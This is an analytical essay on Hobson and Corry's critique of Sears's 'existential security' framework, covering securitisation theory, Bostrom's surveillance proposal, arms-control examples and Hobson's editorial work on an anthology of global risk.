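In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) argued that security policy should put the survival of humankind first. He focused on "anthropogenic existential threats", human-made dangers that could cause the collapse of civilisation or, at worst, extinction. He thought the two existing frameworks for security policy dealt with these threats badly. National security protects a state, usually from other states, and human security protects individuals from dangers such as hunger and violence. Sears warned that the national security framework could even make existential threats worse. For example, states that acquired nuclear weapons to protect themselves have together created the means of destroying civilisation.

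Under Sears's alternative, existential security, states and global institutions would protect humankind through their capabilities, mutual restraint and resilience, and would plan across generations.

Sears based this on securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and others in the "Copenhagen School" developed in the 1990s. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures against it seem justified. The thing to be protected is called the "referent object". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the threat does not have to be real for this to work, but somebody with influence has to make the claim and an audience has to accept it.

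A health minister who calls a new strain of influenza a burden on hospitals will have to compete with schools and roads for money. If she persuades parliament that the strain threatens the nation's survival, she may be able to close the borders by decree. The referent object here is the nation, whereas in Sears's framework it is humankind.

Sears presented the paper to CSER online in May 2020. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, CSER researcher Belfield (2023) writes that it set off a long debate there about securitisation, which might be necessary to make states cooperate but which governments could also use to justify illegitimate or counterproductive policies. Someone drafted a paper disagreeing with Sears, but Belfield does not say who.

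### Who counts as humanity

Hobson and Corry first criticise the referent object, a single threatened humanity. They argue that this idea ignores large differences in who produces extreme risks and who is exposed to them. With climate change, for example, a farmer in the Sahel who has emitted very little carbon may lose her livelihood, while people who have emitted far more can afford to adapt. The word "humanity" also has a bad history, because Europeans who claimed to act for humanity or civilisation often classed other peoples as "savages", closer to nature than to themselves.

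People may not be equally exposed to existential risk. Extinction would kill everyone, but existential risk also includes collapses that some people would survive, in which wealth and location would matter a great deal. Even when everyone faces the same danger, people may disagree about what to give up to reduce it.

### When a risk becomes a threat

Hobson and Corry's next argument relies on Corry's 2012 distinction between threats and risks. A threat is direct and looming, like an army on the border. A risk concerns the conditions that make future harm possible, such as the spread of laboratory skills that someone might misuse. An emergency can end when the army withdraws, but the conditions for misuse never quite go away. If governments meet risks with the exceptional powers they reserve for threats, those powers could spread and become permanent.

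Their main example is Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but someone may eventually draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He imagines that people could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would use it to destroy cities, and punishing them afterwards would not undo the damage.

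A civilisation in that position would need to stop almost every attempt in advance, and would need some form of global governance to deal with states that refused to take part. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. Hobson and Corry call the result "pervasive planetary surveillance and pre-emptive global micro-policing", and see it as the most dramatic sign of where using security thinking uncritically may lead.

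The example fits their argument well because nobody has yet drawn a black ball. A government worried about homemade pandemic viruses would not know who might make one or when, so it might watch everyone who bought the equipment. Ten years without an incident would not show that it could stop watching, since the next buyer might be dangerous.

They are less fair to Bostrom when they write that he advocates extensive exceptional measures as a matter of urgency. He presents the hypothesis as a reason to reconsider the harms and benefits of surveillance and stronger global governance, but he does not claim to have shown that it is true, and he discusses the dangers of both measures. Hobson and Corry also do not discuss whether such a cheap and destructive technology is likely to appear. If it is, refusing surveillance would also lead to terrible harm.

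Hobson and Corry credit the general criticism to an earlier paper, Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021). The paper describes a "techno-utopian approach" that dominates the most widely read work on existential risk and can support exceptional actions to avoid catastrophe.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use Corry's distinction more hopefully. They studied 25 statements about artificial intelligence by American government bodies, technical organisations and news media. Talk of threats tended to come with a named adversary and a case for extraordinary measures, whereas talk of risks went with regulation, monitoring and safety margins. They conclude that risk management makes lasting cooperation easier. On this view, thinking in terms of risk is fairly safe by itself, and the danger that worries Hobson and Corry arises when governments combine it with emergency powers.

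### National security on a planetary scale

Hobson and Corry doubt Sears's claim that the logic of security stays the same whatever is being protected. They point out that Wæver's model describes how security worked in a particular period, after the United States and others had moved from ministries of war to institutions of "national security" around 1940, and that it assumes sovereign states with enemies. Wæver had used it to criticise scholars who wanted to treat the environment or poverty as security issues without asking how "us and them" thinking would affect those fields.

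Planetary security might therefore retain habits of national security, such as assuming that a state-like authority must act for the whole world. Hobson and Corry do not say who would be "them" if all of humanity is "us". Presumably it would be anyone the authorities considered dangerous to the rest, such as a government that refused inspections or a biologist who worked without a licence.

The two authors draw on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides when normal rules no longer apply. On this view, whoever defines humanity and chooses how to protect it would gain that kind of power. They fear that existential security could become the responsibility of "a global security elite" working within existing international hierarchies, and that the interests of the strongest could be mistaken for those of humanity.

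Hobson and Corry still think highly of Sears. They consider him the first in Existential Risk Studies to define security explicitly and build a policy framework on it, while others had left the idea vague or assumed that more security was good. Because he stated his assumptions, others could criticise them. Hobson and Corry also accept that some hazards cross every border and that it is worth asking what form security should take in response.

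### Testing the critique

Sears had already conceded part of the case. In September 2020 he told Belfield that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" in trying to create a single humanity. He added that different communities may fear different things, and that a global priority needs a truly global discussion. He also did not treat everyone as equally responsible. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a 2021 paper in which he compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and artificial intelligence. He found that only China, Russia and the United States could threaten humanity's existence, and he wrote of their "differential responsibility".

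Sears's doctoral dissertation contains a stronger reply. It asks why states so often fail to take extraordinary action for the survival of humankind, and examines the Biological Weapons Convention, attempts to control atomic energy in the 1940s, and artificial intelligence since 2014. Sears concluded that the great powers decide the outcome, and that when each of them sees the issue as a matter of national security, they fear their rivals more than the common danger. If he was right, the usual problem is that states do too little in humanity's name, and a planetary emergency regime is fairly unlikely.

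But Sears's finding also partly supports Hobson and Corry. If three great powers decide which dangers count, any emergency measures will probably suit those powers.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a useful test of appeals to humanity because states declare in its preamble that they are acting "for the sake of all mankind". It did not produce global surveillance or permanent emergency powers, which suggests that such appeals can lead to an ordinary treaty. However, the Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Belfield asks whether such a treaty should count as a success. More intrusive inspection might have exposed the programme, but would also have raised the question of who inspects whom.

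Existential security can also mean limiting the powerful. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, applies the idea to nuclear weapons and argues for abolition and a "common security" arrangement among the great powers. This would strip the strongest states of the weapons that set them apart, so it is hard to describe as extending their power. Lewis-Jones thinks the idea will succeed only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. That may be realistic, but it keeps the national outlook that Hobson and Corry distrust.

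Lewis-Jones does not cite Hobson and Corry's article, and no direct published reply to it has turned up. The same issue of the journal included Bernstein (2023), *Existential security and the governance challenge*, whose subtitle refers to the "antinomies", or contradictions, of securitisation, so Bernstein evidently saw a tension there too.

The main gap in their article is practical. They ask, but do not answer, whether existential security would bring necessary collective emergency measures or erode normal politics, and they propose no institution or procedure. If an engineered virus began to spread, governments would have to decide within days about travel, laboratories and vaccines, and a warning about the word "humanity" would not help them choose. Martin Rees, one of CSER's founders, told Physics Today (2026) that a lone person in a laboratory can create a pathogen, and that he worries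 about how to remove that risk "without intrusive surveillance".

The article's concerns suggest some safeguards, though it doesn't list any. Emergency powers could expire unless legislatures renewed them, and poorer countries could have votes in the body that declares an emergency. Ordinary regulation, including the UK coordinating body that Hobson proposed in 2022, can also reduce the need to declare emergencies. None of this would settle the case of the lone biologist. The article reasonably contains no plan, since it is only a few pages long and is meant to question a concept, but a policymaker who accepts all of it would still need one.

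### Technology and ecological harm

In the undated CSER interview *Tom Hobson, Research Associate*, Hobson also says, more plainly, that humanity "isn't one homogenous entity" and that the harms and benefits of present social orders fall very unequally. He says he works on existential risk because he believes many of the ways people now organise their societies are incompatible with the long-term survival of the species and the planet.

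He is sceptical of talk about "disruptive technologies". He worries that advanced technologies are just as likely to reproduce, or even accelerate, problems of the societies that make them, such as inequality and resource depletion. He studied something similar in his doctorate on military visions of the future, where new weapons also reflected older assumptions.

Gene editing is an example, though not one Hobson gives. The first approved gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, a remarkable medical advance, went on sale in the United States for $2.2 million per patient, while most people with the disease live in sub-Saharan Africa. A technology can transform a field of science without much changing the distribution of health. But cheap, heat-stable smallpox vaccine helped to rid even the poorest countries of the disease. Hobson says "just as likely", which leaves room for such cases,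 but he does not explain what determines the outcome.

Hobson thinks the biggest current challenges are all likely to result from, or accompany, exploitative resource extraction and damage to the planet, and he finds it hard not to be pessimistic about climate collapse. The link to extraction and environmental damage is plausible for food shortages and for some new infections, which can reach people when they clear forests. It is much less plausible for nuclear war, which has more to do with military rivalry. Hobson was answering a general question about present challenges, so he may not have meant the claim to cover every catastrophe that his colleagues study.

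### *An Anthology of Global Risk*

Hobson had more room to develop such ideas as an editor. *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) collects 23 chapters by researchers in and around CSER, some of them previously published. The 718-page book is free to read and accompanies *The Era of Global Risk*. It is meant for researchers, but Beard and Hobson also wanted general readers to be able to follow it. Its four sections cover the field's history and ideas, its methods (including the chapter on ParEvo), the causes and effects of extreme risks, and policy.

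In their introduction, the editors, Beard and Hobson, compare modern thinking about catastrophe with the ancient story of the flood. In most versions, an outside force sends a single disaster because of human failings, and one man who knows it is coming saves himself, his family and some animals. The editors see the same pattern when people hope to survive a nuclear winter in a bunker, or try to predict exactly which germ will cause the worst pandemic. They say people often ask them what to worry about most, as if survival depended on naming the right disaster.

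The editors prefer accounts in which danger builds up slowly inside social and technical systems, and people survive because everyone has become more resilient. In the chapter on volcanoes, for example, Lara Mani and colleagues argue that a moderate eruption could do worldwide harm if it struck near a concentration of important trade routes or factories, so part of the risk comes from where people have built things. On policy, the editors favour preventing disasters rather than surviving them, and spreading power rather than serving "elite latter-day Noahs", a concern about elites that Hobson and Corry had raised a year earlier.

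The comparison is a good way to notice habits of thought, but a story can resemble a myth and still be true, as the editors say. An asteroid impact would be very like the flood, and predicting one is useful. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, a technique that would only help if astronomers detected the dangerous asteroid in advance.

The selection also favours the editors' side of the argument. It includes Cremer and Kemp's attack on the techno-utopian approach but no chapter by Bostrom, whose definitions of existential risk remain the most popular. The book is therefore a better guide to the thinking around CSER than to the whole field.

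### Artificial intelligence

Hobson has published very little about artificial intelligence, and always with a co-author. In the 2023 article, Hobson and Corry mention that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had met industry leaders to discuss existential risks from AI. They use the meeting to show that the idea of existential risk was entering mainstream politics, but they do not assess the risks from AI.

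In the anthology's introduction, Beard and Hobson write that research on existential risk still focuses "arguably disproportionately" on hazards from technologies that many people in the field also want to develop, such as AI and biotechnology. They trace this to the transhumanists (people who hope to improve human beings through technology) who helped start the field. They also see a modern version of the flood story in the tale of an AI that people build too hastily and that eliminates them because it is indifferent to human values.

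These remarks are about how researchers divide their attention and what stories they tell. They do not give a view on how dangerous AI is, and it is unclear which of the two editors wrote them. Other people wrote the anthology's chapters on early warning signs of more powerful AI and on autonomous weapons.

Hobson does not mention AI in the interview, and CSER's *Tom Hobson* profile lists no work on it. Searches turn up no public statement by him about AI from 2025 or 2026, so his opinion of systems released since the anthology came out is unknown.
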